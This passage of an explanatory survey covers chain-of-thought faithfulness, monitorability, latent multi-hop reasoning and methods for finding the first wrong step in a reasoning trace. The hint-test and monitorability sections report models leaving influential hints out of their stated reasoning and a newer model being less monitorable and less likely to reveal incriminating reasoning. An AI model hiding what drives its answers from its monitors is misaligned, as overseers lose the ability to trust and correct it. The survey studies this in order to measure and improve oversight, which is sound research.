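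Error correction also complicates the test. In one chain of thought, the researchers inserted the claim that seeing a full moon turns people into werewolves. The model went on to conclude that nothing special happens at a full moon, and kept its correct answer. The test counts this as a sign of ignored reasoning, though a reader might prefer a model that recovers from errors. A model that answers each subquestion in a fresh context has less opportunity to correct an absurd earlier answer, so factored decomposition would score higher even if the model used its steps in the same way. Also, not every inserted mistake should change the answer. Radhakrishnan and colleagues judged that somewhat more than two thirds of the altered traces contained an error that almost certainly should.

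Even when an answer depends on the steps, they may not fully account for it. One test question asks when you should watch out for vampires. The options are "never" (because they aren't real), "at night", "in dark places", and "during a full moon". In the factored trace, the model concluded that vampires don't exist, that they are active at night, that the moon affects them, and that the time to watch out is a new moon. It then chose "in dark places". Perhaps it treated a new moon as the darkest time, but the trace also supports "never" and "at night", and gives no reason to prefer one option over another. Radhakrishnan and colleagues say that traces occasionally support several options in this way.

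A replication of part of the work by Lanham and colleagues raises a more general doubt about scores of this kind. To compare models of different sizes, they had used the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought. By this measure, larger models were less faithful on most tasks. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the test on three families of open models and found a similar trend under some conditions. They also noticed that a weak model can give the same answer twice simply because it favours one letter. To correct for this, they calculated

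$$\frac{P(\text{same answer with and without reasoning})}{P(\text{same letter after shuffling the options})}.$$

On questions with four options, a model that always picks "A" scores 1/1 = 1. A model that knows every answer also has a numerator of 1, but after shuffling, the right answer keeps its letter only a quarter of the time, so the model scores 1/0.25 = 4. The supposed measure of unfaithfulness therefore increases with knowledge. In the experiments, it correlated strongly with accuracy ($R^2 = 0.74$), and Bentham and colleagues doubt that it measures faithfulness at all. The comparison of decomposition methods is less vulnerable to this problem because it uses the same model and questions throughout.

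### What a fresh context takes away

A subquestion answered in a fresh context needs to make sense by itself. The model sometimes wrote subquestions that didn't, so the call answering them could only guess or return "Unknown". Sometimes the model then repeated the same unanswerable subquestion instead of adding the missing information. These failures probably explain some of the lost accuracy.

Factored decomposition can also make a model look less biased than it is. In another experiment, users described their views before asking about politics, philosophy or language technology. A model unaffected by those views should disagree with the user about 50% of the time. It disagreed in 14.7% of cases with factored decomposition, 4.7% with chain of thought and 5.2% with chain-of-thought decomposition. Radhakrishnan and colleagues don't count this as evidence of greater faithfulness. The model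 openly discussed the user's views in its reasoning, so there was no hidden bias to remove. Factored decomposition probably increased disagreement only because the subquestions left those views out.

Factored decomposition keeps a suggested answer out of the calls that answer subquestions, as long as the model doesn't copy it into them. This helps with diagnosis, but the advantage comes from controlling what each call receives. The result for suggested answers therefore doesn't show that the model has become better at reporting its reasons either.

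All these results come from one model, built on the same base as Claude 1.3, and the three-way comparison appears to have no published replication on newer models. Within each call, a reasoning model would also write a long chain of thought, whose faithfulness would need testing.

### Hints and reasoning models

Newer studies mostly apply the biasing test to free-form reasoning. In the usual version, the model answers a question twice, once with a hint and once without. When the hint changes the answer, researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint, and they report the share of these cases in which it does.

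Reasoning models seem to report how they reached an answer more faithfully than non-reasoning models. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that seven non-reasoning models rarely mentioned the hint. The reasoning models mentioned it more often, though the rate varied greatly with the type of hint.

Reasoning models can still fail to acknowledge hints most of the time. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 with correct and incorrect hints. The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process* reports that Claude acknowledged the hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, falling to 20% and 29% on potentially harmful prompts. A forum summary with the same title as Anthropic's paper limits the conclusion to settings like these, where the model can do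 the task without writing out its reasoning.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions and six types of hint, all pointing to wrong answers. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The share of those cases in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained almost none of the variation.

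DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, almost twice its earlier 39%. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since the earlier test, and that the new judge had a broader definition of acknowledgement. The choice of judge certainly matters. Young used two on the same traces:

| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Keyword search, then a panel of three models |
| --- | --- | --- |
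| "You chose this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer the grading system expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor's opinion is the most acknowledged hint according to the keyword search, but the second least acknowledged according to Claude Sonnet 4. Much of this gap is probably because the keyword search accepts any mention of the professor, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the reasoning relied on the professor's opinion. A model can mention the opinion and then give unrelated reasons for agreeing with it. An acknowledgement rate therefore means little without the judge's criteria.

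How often a person sees the hint mentioned also depends on which text they can read. In a rougher keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the private reasoning traces and 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this as suppression, but the models were told only to select an answer, so they may have left out the hint because they weren't asked for an explanation.

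Evidence on whether longer reasoning is more faithful is mixed. Young found that longer reasoning did not consistently go with more acknowledgement across models. The Anthropic researchers found that unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer, but *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* reports that, in a pair of responses, the one that didn't mention the hint was usually shorter.

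### An omission may only be an omission

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to calling reasoning unfaithful whenever it omits a hint that influenced the answer. A short text can't describe everything that influenced an answer, so the reasoning may be accurate but incomplete. They ran the hint test on three small models, and at least 80% of the traces influenced by the hint didn't mention it. They then replaced the reasoning in those traces with three dots. The answer changed in over 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% for one model, so the steps often affected the answer.

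They also sampled each problem 128 times to see whether any of the traces would mention the hint. If $n$ samples switch to the hinted answer and $c$ of those mention the hint, the chance of finding at least one mention among $k$ of them is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}.$$

When the hint was the professor's opinion, this score averaged close to 0.9 for one model at $k = 16$ but stayed below 0.5 for the other two. Extra samples made little difference for hints in metadata or formatting. Even a score near 0.9 can occur when few traces mention the hint. If only 17 of 128 do, the formula gives 0.91, but someone who reads one trace has an 87% chance of finding no mention of it.

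A stronger part of their argument separates the hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the steps. Let $P(q, s)$ be the probability of the hinted answer given question $q$ and steps $s$. With $q_h$ for the question including the hint and $s_h$ for the steps the model writes after seeing it,

$$\text{direct} = P(q_h, s) - P(q, s), \qquad \text{indirect} = P(q, s_h) - P(q, s),$$

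averaged over questions. Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 10% without the hint. If adding the hint but keeping the old steps raises it to 30%, the direct effect is 20 points. If removing the hint but keeping the new steps gives 40%, the indirect effect is 30 points. In that case, the steps influence the answer even though they never mention the hint.

With the professor's opinion as the hint, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect in every test of the three small models. The direct effect was generally larger when metadata revealed the answer. In Qwen-3-32B, a reasoning model, the metadata hint had a negative indirect effect, so the steps written after the hint made the model less likely to give the hinted answer. Only 36% of the mentions of hints reported by their automatic judge were real, but the results from replacing the reasoning held when they kept only traces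 without any of the hint's words.

This is good evidence that a trace can influence an answer without mentioning the hint, but such a trace isn't a sufficient explanation. Knowing that "Berlin" caused "Germany" is useful to someone trying to repair a wrong answer. But a trace that omits the user's suggestion doesn't explain why the model wrote "Berlin", whether the omission counts as unfaithfulness or incompleteness.

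### From faithfulness to monitorability

Some researchers now measure monitorability instead of faithfulness, partly because faithfulness is hard to establish. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably a monitor can infer a property, such as whether the model is cheating, from the available reasoning. Monitorability therefore depends on the monitor as well as the model. The reasoning can omit a great deal and still contain enough evidence to infer the property.

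*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) describes three kinds of test. An intervention test changes the input, for example by adding a hint, and measures whether a monitor can detect the corresponding change in reasoning. A process test uses problems with a limited set of solution paths, one of which the model must have taken. An outcome-property test looks for evidence that the model used a known property of the output in its decision. DiffusionGemma wrote less than the corresponding Gemma model but was about as monitorable, even though earlier work had found that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor.

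Intervention tests and the hint experiments share a weakness. A model that gives the hinted answer after seeing a hint might have given it anyway, in which case there is no influence to acknowledge. *Learning to Be Monitored* warns that a higher detection score therefore doesn't necessarily mean better detection of outcomes the intervention caused. Repeating each question several times without the hint would show how often the answer changes by chance, but Young ran each unhinted question only once.

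Monitorability can also improve without the answer depending more on the steps. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) followed models through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Monitorability rose with some training data but not all, and the gains coincided with more attention to the prompt rather than stronger dependence on the reasoning. Monitorability can also fall from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought.

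## Can intermediate predictions be read from a model that does not state them?

When a language model answers a two-step question directly, researchers can often find the unstated intermediate result in its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. They can also interrupt a chain of thought at several points and force an answer each time, which gives a series of predictions. Neither method proves that the model used these intermediate results to reach its final answer.

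### Looking for the bridge entity

*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) studied direct answers to prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". A model that works in steps has to identify John Lennon before it can write "Yoko Ono". Researchers call this unstated intermediate result the bridge entity because it connects the two facts.

To look for it, Biran and colleagues used a method called Patchscopes, which takes two runs of the model:

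1. Run the original prompt and record the activation at the last token of "Imagine" in one layer.
2. Run a second prompt, which describes Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung in a few words each and ends with the placeholder "x".
3. During this second run, replace the activation at "x" with the recorded one and let the model continue writing.
4. If the model writes about John Lennon, count the bridge entity as present in the recorded layer.

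Patching moves an activation from one run or layer to another. The logit lens is a simpler method that needs no second run. It converts an activation directly into word probabilities, as the network's final layer would.

Biran and colleagues excluded prompts that a model could complete without the song title or without the word "performer". They then compared prompts that each model got right with prompts that it got wrong despite answering both single-step questions correctly. The table shows how often they found the bridge entity, the average layer where it first appeared, and the result of a repair described below.

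| Model (layers) | Found, right answers | Found, wrong answers | First layer, right / wrong | Wrong answers repaired |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA 2 7B (32) | 56% | 41% | 8.9 / 9.1 | 41% |
| LLaMA 2 13B (40) | 49% | 48% | 7.7 / 7.4 | 32% |
| LLaMA 3 8B (32) | 46% | 46% | 8.9 / 11.9 | 39% |
| LLaMA 3 70B (80) | 63% | 57% | 27.1 / 29.2 | 57% |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 75% | 78% | 5.4 / 4.9 | 66% |
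| Pythia 12B (36) | 73% | 61% | 5.0 / 6.3 | 63% |

The bridge entity usually appears in the early layers, and the final answer appears later, at the last token of the prompt. This order suggests the models work in two steps.

The percentages are harder to interpret. The criterion was generous, because the researchers tried each recorded activation in every layer of the second run, sampled three continuations each time, and needed only one mention of Lennon. But the method also misses answers that the model represents. When the model answered correctly, it must have represented the final answer somewhere, yet the method found that answer in only 71% to 86% of cases.

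### Too late for the second step?

In four of the six models, the bridge entity appeared in later layers on average when the answer was wrong. Biran and colleagues suggest that the second lookup then starts too late, when the remaining layers no longer hold the fact it needs. Zhang and colleagues' small networks failed for a similar reason.

To test this, Biran and colleagues took an activation from a late layer, put it back into an earlier layer at the same token, and let the model continue from there. This back-patching gives the model a second pass through some of its layers. It corrected 32% to 66% of the wrong answers when applied at "Imagine" and 36% to 62% at the last token of the prompt.

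These rates are upper limits because an answer counted as repaired if any pair of layers worked. A model with 32 layers has 496 pairs to try, so some repairs may be accidental. Biran and colleagues acknowledge that back-patching isn't a practical way to answer questions, since nobody knows in advance which pair to use.

The evidence for a delay is also modest. The largest difference is three layers, and in Pythia 6.9B, which had the highest repair rate, the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier when the model failed than when it succeeded. Lateness is probably one cause among several. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes another cause, reported by Yu and colleagues. The upper layers can give the bridge entity so much weight that it outranks the correct answer, which would explain why some models answered "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's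 country.

### Present but not used

In half of the models in the table, the bridge entity appeared about as often before wrong answers as before right ones, so its presence is little help in predicting whether the second step will succeed.

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, measured the two steps separately in LLaMA 2 models. For example, they prompted the models for the mother of the singer of "Superstition". For the first step, they used the logit lens to check whether this prompt made "Stevie Wonder" more probable inside the model than a prompt about a different song did. It did in about 70% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. For the second step, they changed the activations to strengthen the recall of Stevie Wonder, then checked whether the model's answer moved closer to the one it gives when the prompt names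 him. This happened in about 60% of cases. Both effects occurred in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% by chance.

The results vary a lot by type of question. For up to 23% of the 52 types, Yang and colleagues found both effects in more than 80% of cases. But overall, the models seem better at recalling the bridge entity than at using it.

Zhang and colleagues could test this more cleanly because their networks had learned only invented facts. By the fifth of eight layers, the logit lens gave the bridge entity a high probability. They replaced the activation there with one recorded from a different fact about the same entity, which is like using the activation for "John Lennon" from a prompt about another of his songs. Early in training, this usually made the answer wrong. Later, at about the time the networks began to answer new two-step questions, the answer usually stayed correct. Replacing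 the activation with random noise lowered accuracy, which confirms that the networks relied on that activation.

The lower layers formed the bridge entity even for the two-step questions that the networks never learned to answer. Someone reading the fifth layer would have found the right intermediate result, even though the network's final answer was wrong. Zhang and colleagues then trained the upper layers to look up the second facts from activations instead of words, and accuracy rose substantially.

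Decoding can show that information is present in a model, but it takes an intervention to show that later layers use it. This is because an ordinary language model can reach its answer by many other routes, unlike a concept bottleneck, which forces the answer to pass through the named units.

### Right answers without the middle result

One of those routes is a shortcut, in which the model goes straight from something in the question to an associated answer. In the *Metropolis* question, the association between the film and Germany gives a wrong answer, but such associations often give the right one. For example, a model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born could work out that she was born in 1984 and that the United States hosted the Games that year. It could also answer "the United States" because the actress and the country often appear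 together in text.

*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test that makes shortcuts less likely. It includes only questions whose subject and answer never appeared together in a collection of 4.8 billion documents, and excludes those that a model could answer with the subject removed. Among the remaining questions for which a model knew both facts, GPT-4o answered 7.6% correctly without writing any steps and 92.8% with a chain of thought. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 8.4% correctly without steps. On similar questions without these precautions, models scored about three times as high on average.

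GPT-4o succeeded on 84.5% of the questions where the bridge entity (the middle result) was a country, but on only 5.7% where it was a year. The overall score is low mostly because 6,975 of the 7,232 questions have a year as the bridge entity. Only 166 have a country, so the high score comes from a small sample.

Yang and colleagues also checked the celebrity questions that Press and colleagues used to measure the compositionality gap. For 85% of them, the subject and answer appeared together in a single public training corpus. If shortcuts produced some of the correct answers, models fail to combine facts more often than the reported gap suggests.

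Pan and colleagues review further evidence that models take shortcuts. Ju and colleagues traced some failed attempts to edit a model's knowledge to neurons that link the subject of a question directly to its answer, since correcting an intermediate fact does not help if the model doesn't use it. In arithmetic, Lin and colleagues found that models treated operations as if their order didn't matter, and that performance fell sharply when the premises came in random order.

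The survey also says that models skip the bridge entity entirely on questions that allow shortcuts. The 2024 experiment by Yang and colleagues supports a weaker claim. Using Patchscopes on Mistral 7B, they found the bridge entity more often for questions about countries than for questions about years, but this result doesn't compare questions with and without shortcuts.

But shortcuts don't explain every success. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes models trained on invented facts, such as that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python. The models could often say who created Kevin's favourite language, an answer they can't have memorised. They succeeded when the two facts needed for the answer appeared together in training or in the prompt. Yang and colleagues also had the complete training record of a small model, OLMo 7B, so they could confirm that the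 subjects and answers of certain questions had never appeared in the same training sequence. The model had learned both facts for 110 of these questions, and it answered 13 of the 110 correctly at some point in training.

These models are from 2024 or earlier, so the success rates are probably out of date. The variation between question types is a better guide. It means a diagnosis based on an unstated intermediate result may work for one kind of question and fail for another that looks almost the same.

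### Forcing an answer from partial reasoning

A chain of thought offers more places to look. Researchers can stop it after each step $k$ and force an answer, as in the truncation test for faithfulness. Here the answers themselves are the intermediate predictions, and plotting them against $k$ shows where they change. For the *Metropolis* question, the results might look like this:

| Reasoning so far | Forced answer |
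| --- | --- |
| None | Germany |
| Fritz Lang directed the film. | Germany |
| He was born in Vienna. | Austria |
| Vienna is in Austria. | Austria |

The answer changes when the birthplace appears, so that step probably matters most. A change from "Austria" to "Germany" would instead show where to start looking for an error. One run isn't enough, because an answer can change by chance. A forced answer can also be wrong even when the reasoning so far contains no mistake, because the model may not have reached the relevant fact yet.

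*Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, which found the 40% fall in final accuracy after a wrong first step, measured only the first point on this curve. It counted a new step each time the model wrote "Alternatively", so the first step could be a complete attempt at the problem. The researchers sampled 64 traces for each of 60 competition problems and dropped the problems that a model always or never solved. For a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the correlation between the correctness of the forced answer and that of the final answer was 0.60. The model went on reasoning for about as long after a right forced answer as after a wrong one.

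Difficulty could explain part of this correlation, since hard problems produce both bad starts and bad endings. The researchers therefore intervened by taking the model's own correct conclusion, removing the sentences that stated the final answer, and presenting the rest as its first reasoning step. In a second version, they also changed any remaining instances of the correct value by 1 or 10. The model then continued from the word "Alternatively".

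| Model | Final accuracy, correct first step | Final accuracy, altered first step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.8% | 28.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.4% | 37.0% |

The models clearly use the first step and often fail to detect a wrong number in it. But a polished solution with one wrong value is probably more persuasive than an ordinary first attempt. On the same researchers' separate benchmark of flawed first steps, the largest loss among eight models was 11.4%.

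Scoring the first step can also save computation. The researchers generated the first 512 tokens of 64 solutions to each problem, scored them with a model trained to judge reasoning steps, and completed only the most promising. This matched the accuracy of voting over 64 complete solutions with up to 70% less computation.

### Predicting success before the reasoning ends

Another approach is to predict whether the final answer will be right, without asking for an answer. In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier to do this from a language model's activations. They had Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B solve mathematics problems and recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the models wrote anything. For comparison, they trained BERT, an older text classifier, on the text alone.

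Half of the solutions in each test set were correct, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The table shows how often each classifier predicted the outcome correctly.

| Model and problems | Text only, before reasoning | Activations, before reasoning | Activations, after all the reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, algebra (AQuA) | 53.5% | 60.0% | 69.4% |
| Llama, olympiad | 69.1% | 76.4% | 75.9% |
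| Llama, Chinese school exams | 66.2% | 69.1% | 70.9% |
| Mistral, algebra (AQuA) | 60.1% | 64.7% | 80.2% |
| Mistral, olympiad | 68.8% | 71.8% | 75.9% |
| Mistral, Chinese school exams | 65.5% | 67.1% | 71.4% |

The classifier may be recognising hard questions, which is a simpler explanation than Afzal and colleagues' conclusion that the activations contain information about intermediate calculations. On the olympiad and school problems, BERT achieves most of the improvement over guessing from the question text alone, and the remaining advantage of 1.6 to 7.3 points could arise because Llama and Mistral represent questions better than BERT does. The models also had to stop after 512 tokens, so some failures may be long solutions that were cut off, which a classifier might also predict from the question.

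Reading more of the reasoning does not reliably improve the prediction. For Llama on olympiad problems, the prediction was no better at the end than at the start. For Mistral on algebra, it rose from 64.7% to 80.2%, but nearly all of the gain came in the last tenth of the reasoning. Between 60% and 90% of the way through, the text-only classifier was slightly better.

Even an accurate forecast wouldn't identify the faulty step, but it could help decide when to stop reasoning or where to spend more computation. In a first test of stopping early, Afzal and colleagues found that partial reasoning gave slightly more correct answers than no reasoning, but fewer than complete reasoning.

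### Finding the parts of the network behind a wrong step

Some researchers have recently looked inside the network for the cause of a wrong token in the written reasoning. *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks that grow longer without needing a new skill, such as multiplying larger numbers, and finds that a few types of error cause most failures. In a worded odd-or-even puzzle with 50 actions, 78.6% of the errors came from recalling the wrong name. The model could carry out the procedure but passed on the wrong input, much like the non-local errors that Cohen and Cohen describe.

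Li and colleagues then tested the network's attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Qwen2.5-7B has 784 of them. At positions where errors were common, the researchers set the output of one head $a$ to zero and measured the effect on the probability of a token $t$:

$$g_t(a) = p_t(x) - p_t(x \mid a = 0),$$

where $x$ is the text so far. If removing a head raises the probability of the correct token from 0.2 to 0.8, then $g_t(a) = -0.6$, so the head was suppressing the correct token.

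Some attention heads were necessary for any sensible prediction. Among the rest, the heads that supported correct tokens were almost entirely different from those that supported wrong ones, which Li and colleagues call erroneous processing heads. On the odd-or-even puzzle, removing any one of four erroneous processing heads raised the probability of the correct token by about 0.6 on average in the cases the model had got wrong. The model evidently still had the ability to take the correct step, but other processing competed with it.

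Li and colleagues built a system that uses this to correct a model while it generates text. It intervenes when the model's next-token prediction is unusually uncertain. A small classifier picks three heads from a short list, the system removes each in turn, and a vote decides the token. Average accuracy over seven tasks rose from 41.7% to 48.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, the largest gain among four models. For Qwen3-8B, the strongest model, it rose only from 80.5% to 82.1%.

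When the researchers supplied the exact error positions, Qwen2.5-7B reached 61.3%. Much of the difficulty is therefore knowing when to intervene. Sampling a different token at the uncertain positions, without removing any heads, barely helped on the odd-or-even puzzle and did considerable harm on two other tasks. This suggests that the choice of heads to remove matters, not just the second attempt.

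### Maps of which step draws on which

Xu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks*, look at whole steps instead of single tokens. Their method, Step-Saliency, estimates how much each token depends on each earlier one. For a token $t$ and an earlier token $k$, the influence in one layer is

$$I_{t\leftarrow k} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left|A^{(h)}_{t,k}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal L_t}{\partial A^{(h)}_{t,k}}\right|.$$

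Here $A^{(h)}_{t,k}$ is the attention from head $h$ to token $k$, $H$ is the number of heads, and $\mathcal L_t$ is the model's loss on token $t$, which is low when the model assigns that token a high probability. The score is high when the model attends to the earlier token and a small change in that attention would affect the prediction. Xu and colleagues rescale the scores to add up to 1 for each token, then average them over all pairs of tokens with one token from each of two steps. This gives a map of how strongly each step depends on the question and on earlier steps.

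Incorrect traces differed from correct traces for the same problems in two ways. In the lower layers, each step drew mainly on itself and its neighbours and too little on the question ("shallow lock-in"). In the upper layers, the influence of earlier reasoning faded faster, so the final summary drew mostly on itself and the last few steps ("deep decay").

The proposed remedy, StepFlow, adjusts the model's attention and activations as it generates text. In the lower layers, it guarantees certain earlier context a minimum share of each token's attention. Suppose a token gives 85% of its attention to the current step, 5% to the protected context, and 10% to everything else. With a 30% minimum, the protected context's share rises to 30% and the current step's share falls to 60%. In the upper layers, StepFlow adds a scaled-down average of the previous step's activations at the start of each new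 step.

StepFlow raised the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 from 54.9% to 66.7% on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, but only from 72.6% to 74.5% on the 2024 edition. Each edition has only 30 problems, though Xu and colleagues averaged over 16 attempts at each. Across both editions, StepFlow reached 70.6% with about 35% more computation than the unmodified model. Using the same computation for longer reasoning gave 65.0%, and voting over eight solutions gave 70.2% with eight times the original computation.

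This is good evidence that StepFlow helps, but weaker evidence that the maps show why the model failed. StepFlow directly adjusts attention and activations rather than the saliency scores, and Xu and colleagues describe the causal link as suggestive. The link is supported by their finding that the gains were largest when they changed only the lowest and highest quarters of the layers, where the maps had shown the problems.

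The researchers also report that 72% of the corrected failures involved forgotten premises or arithmetic results that the model failed to carry forward. They say this figure covers 60 AIME problems that the baselines failed and StepFlow solved. But the two AIME editions contain only 60 problems in total, and the unmodified models already solved many of them, so it is unclear what the researchers counted. The two patterns describe a trace as a whole, so they can suggest that a model lost track of its earlier work, but they don't identify the first error.

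## How is the first wrong step found?

Activations and attention maps rarely point to a single faulty step, so most methods look for it in the written trace. They look for the first error because later steps build on it, and there is no agreed way to grade steps that build on an error.

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, avoid the problem by labelling prefixes instead of single steps. A prefix is the question plus the first $t$ steps. Let $y_t$ be 1 if that prefix contains an error and 0 if it doesn't. Adding a step can't remove an error that is already there, so for a trace of $T$ steps

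$$y_{t+1} \ge y_t, \qquad y_T = \max(y_1, \dots, y_T).$$

The first error is the smallest $t$ for which $y_t = 1$. For the *Metropolis* trace, where the first error is "Berlin" at step 2, the labels are 0, 1, 1. Because every step after the first error is also labelled 1, a ten-step trace has only 11 possible label sequences, instead of the 1,024 possible if each step were labelled independently, so a labeller needs to give only one number.

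Under this rule, if a model writes "Berlin" and corrects it to "Vienna" two lines later, every later prefix still counts as wrong. This is a minor problem for short solutions that a model writes straight through, but a larger one for reasoning models, which often revise their work.

### Labels from people

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared training on feedback about each step with training on feedback about only the final answer. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues released PRM800K, which contains about 800,000 human labels for steps in math solutions written by a version of GPT-4. Annotators marked each step as positive, negative or neutral. A neutral step might be valid but unhelpful, or subtly misleading.

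The annotators stopped at the first error, which saved effort but left almost no data on what models do after a mistake. The labels also contain errors. Pisano and Navigli (2026) point out in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* that annotators qualified by agreeing with reference labels more than 75% of the time, so up to a quarter of the labels could be wrong. That is a worst case, since 75% was only the minimum needed to qualify.

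### Continuing from each step many times

Math-Shepherd, a method from 2024, replaces the annotators with repeated sampling. It needs only problems with known answers:

1. Cut the trace after step $t$.
2. Have a model finish the solution $N$ times from that point.
3. Record the share of these continuations that reach the correct answer.
4. Repeat for every step and look for a sharp fall.

If 8 of 10 continuations succeed after step 2 but only 1 of 10 after step 3, step 3 is very likely the wrong step. Ten samples per step are enough here because the gap between the success rates is more than four times its standard error. The labels still depend on the rule for converting success rates into labels, and a rule that requires only one successful continuation would label step 3 good.

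Now suppose step 3 is just as wrong, but the model that continues the solution rereads its work and catches the mistake three times in four. When it catches the mistake, it succeeds as often as it did after step 2, and otherwise it fails. The success rate after step 3 is then 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, or about 6 successes in 10 continuations. A fall from 8 successes to 6 is only one standard error, so it could easily be chance. About 40 continuations from each point would be needed to make the fall twice its standard error. If the model caught the mistake every time, the success rate would not fall.

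Sampling therefore measures whether the model can still reach the right answer from a prefix, not whether the steps in that prefix are right. The model can also fail to finish from a prefix whose steps are all right. *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory* (Ton, Taufiq and Liu, 2024) shows this with a small arithmetic task. Llama-3-8B receives two numbers below 100,000, $x$ and $y$, and has to compute $3x$, then $2y$, then their sum. It gets the first step right 80% of the time, the second 98% and the third 42%, and it mostly fails when one number is much larger than the other.

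For such a pair, the addition will probably fail even if the earlier steps are right. Only 7% of continuations from step 1 and 6% from step 2 reached the right sum. When Ton and colleagues used these percentages to classify individual steps, they caught 99% of the wrong steps but also flagged 86% of the right ones as wrong.

The same model wrote the traces and continued them. A stronger model would fail less often at the addition, but it would also recover more often from real mistakes, which would make those mistakes harder to detect.

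### How much does each step add?

Ton and colleagues propose a measure that doesn't require continuations. They train a second model, the supervisor, to predict the correct answer $Y$ from an unfinished trace. If $X_t$ is the trace up to step $t$, the information gain of that step is

$$\text{gain}_t = \log p(Y \mid X_t) - \log p(Y \mid X_{t-1}).$$

A useful step should make the correct answer easier to predict. If the supervisor gives the correct answer a probability of 10% before a step and 40% after it, the step's gain is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. If the next step leaves the probability at 40%, its gain is zero, which suggests that the step may be wrong.

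On the arithmetic task, the average gains were 0.67, 0.24 and 0.027, which correctly pointed to the addition. The measure flagged only 2% of the correct steps but missed about half of the wrong ones.

Another experiment shows why it can help to measure progress towards the answer rather than predict whether the model will eventually succeed. Ton and colleagues had GPT-4 solve grade-school problems with every multiplication deliberately wrong. They selected solutions so that subtraction appeared only alongside multiplication, and therefore only in solutions with wrong answers. A classifier trained to predict whether a solution would succeed gave low scores to both operations, although every subtraction was correct. The average information gain, which measures progress towards the answer, was 0.026 for multiplication and 1.06 for subtraction.

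The results on PRM800K are less clear. Steps that people had marked as correct had an average gain of 0.168, wrong steps 0.058 and neutral steps −0.011. The lower score for neutral steps than for wrong ones suggests that the measure detects a lack of progress more than error. Ton and colleagues left out the neutral steps when they tested the measure as an error detector. It caught 84% of the wrong steps and flagged 37% of the correct ones, compared with 55% and 18% for the classifier.

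The supervisor also has to be trained for the task, and computing the gain requires the correct answer. The measure is therefore suitable for studying past failures, but not for checking a solution when the correct answer is unknown.

### Models that score each step

A process reward model is a language model with a small additional output that scores a solution after every step. It scores all the steps in one pass over the text, and once trained it doesn't need the correct answer.

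Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, give a formula that turns such scores into a probability for each possible position of the first error. Let $r_t$ be the model's probability that step $t$ is correct, given everything before it. The first error is at step $j$ with probability

$$P(j) = r_1 r_2 \cdots r_{j-1}\,(1 - r_j),$$

and the whole trace is correct with probability $r_1 r_2 \cdots r_T$. For a three-step trace with scores of 0.95, 0.30 and 0.40:

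| First error | Calculation | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Step 1 | 0.05 | 5.0% |
| Step 2 | 0.95 × 0.70 | 66.5% |
| Step 3 | 0.95 × 0.30 × 0.60 | 17.1% |
| None | 0.95 × 0.30 × 0.40 | 11.4% |

A process reward model normally learns from step labels that come from people or sampled continuations. Jia and colleagues train one using only whether the final answer was right. This seems to require the model to locate the wrong step before it has learned what a wrong step looks like. To avoid this problem, they assume that a trace is wrong exactly when at least one of its prefixes is wrong. The model gives each prefix a probability of error $p_t$, and training compares a combination of these probabilities with the known outcome.

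The obvious combination is the maximum, but it failed. The complete solution always contains enough information to predict the outcome, so the model learned to judge only the last prefix and gave the earlier ones a meaningless value. Jia and colleagues use a weighted average instead:

$$\hat p = \sum_{t} w_t\, p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\alpha}}.$$

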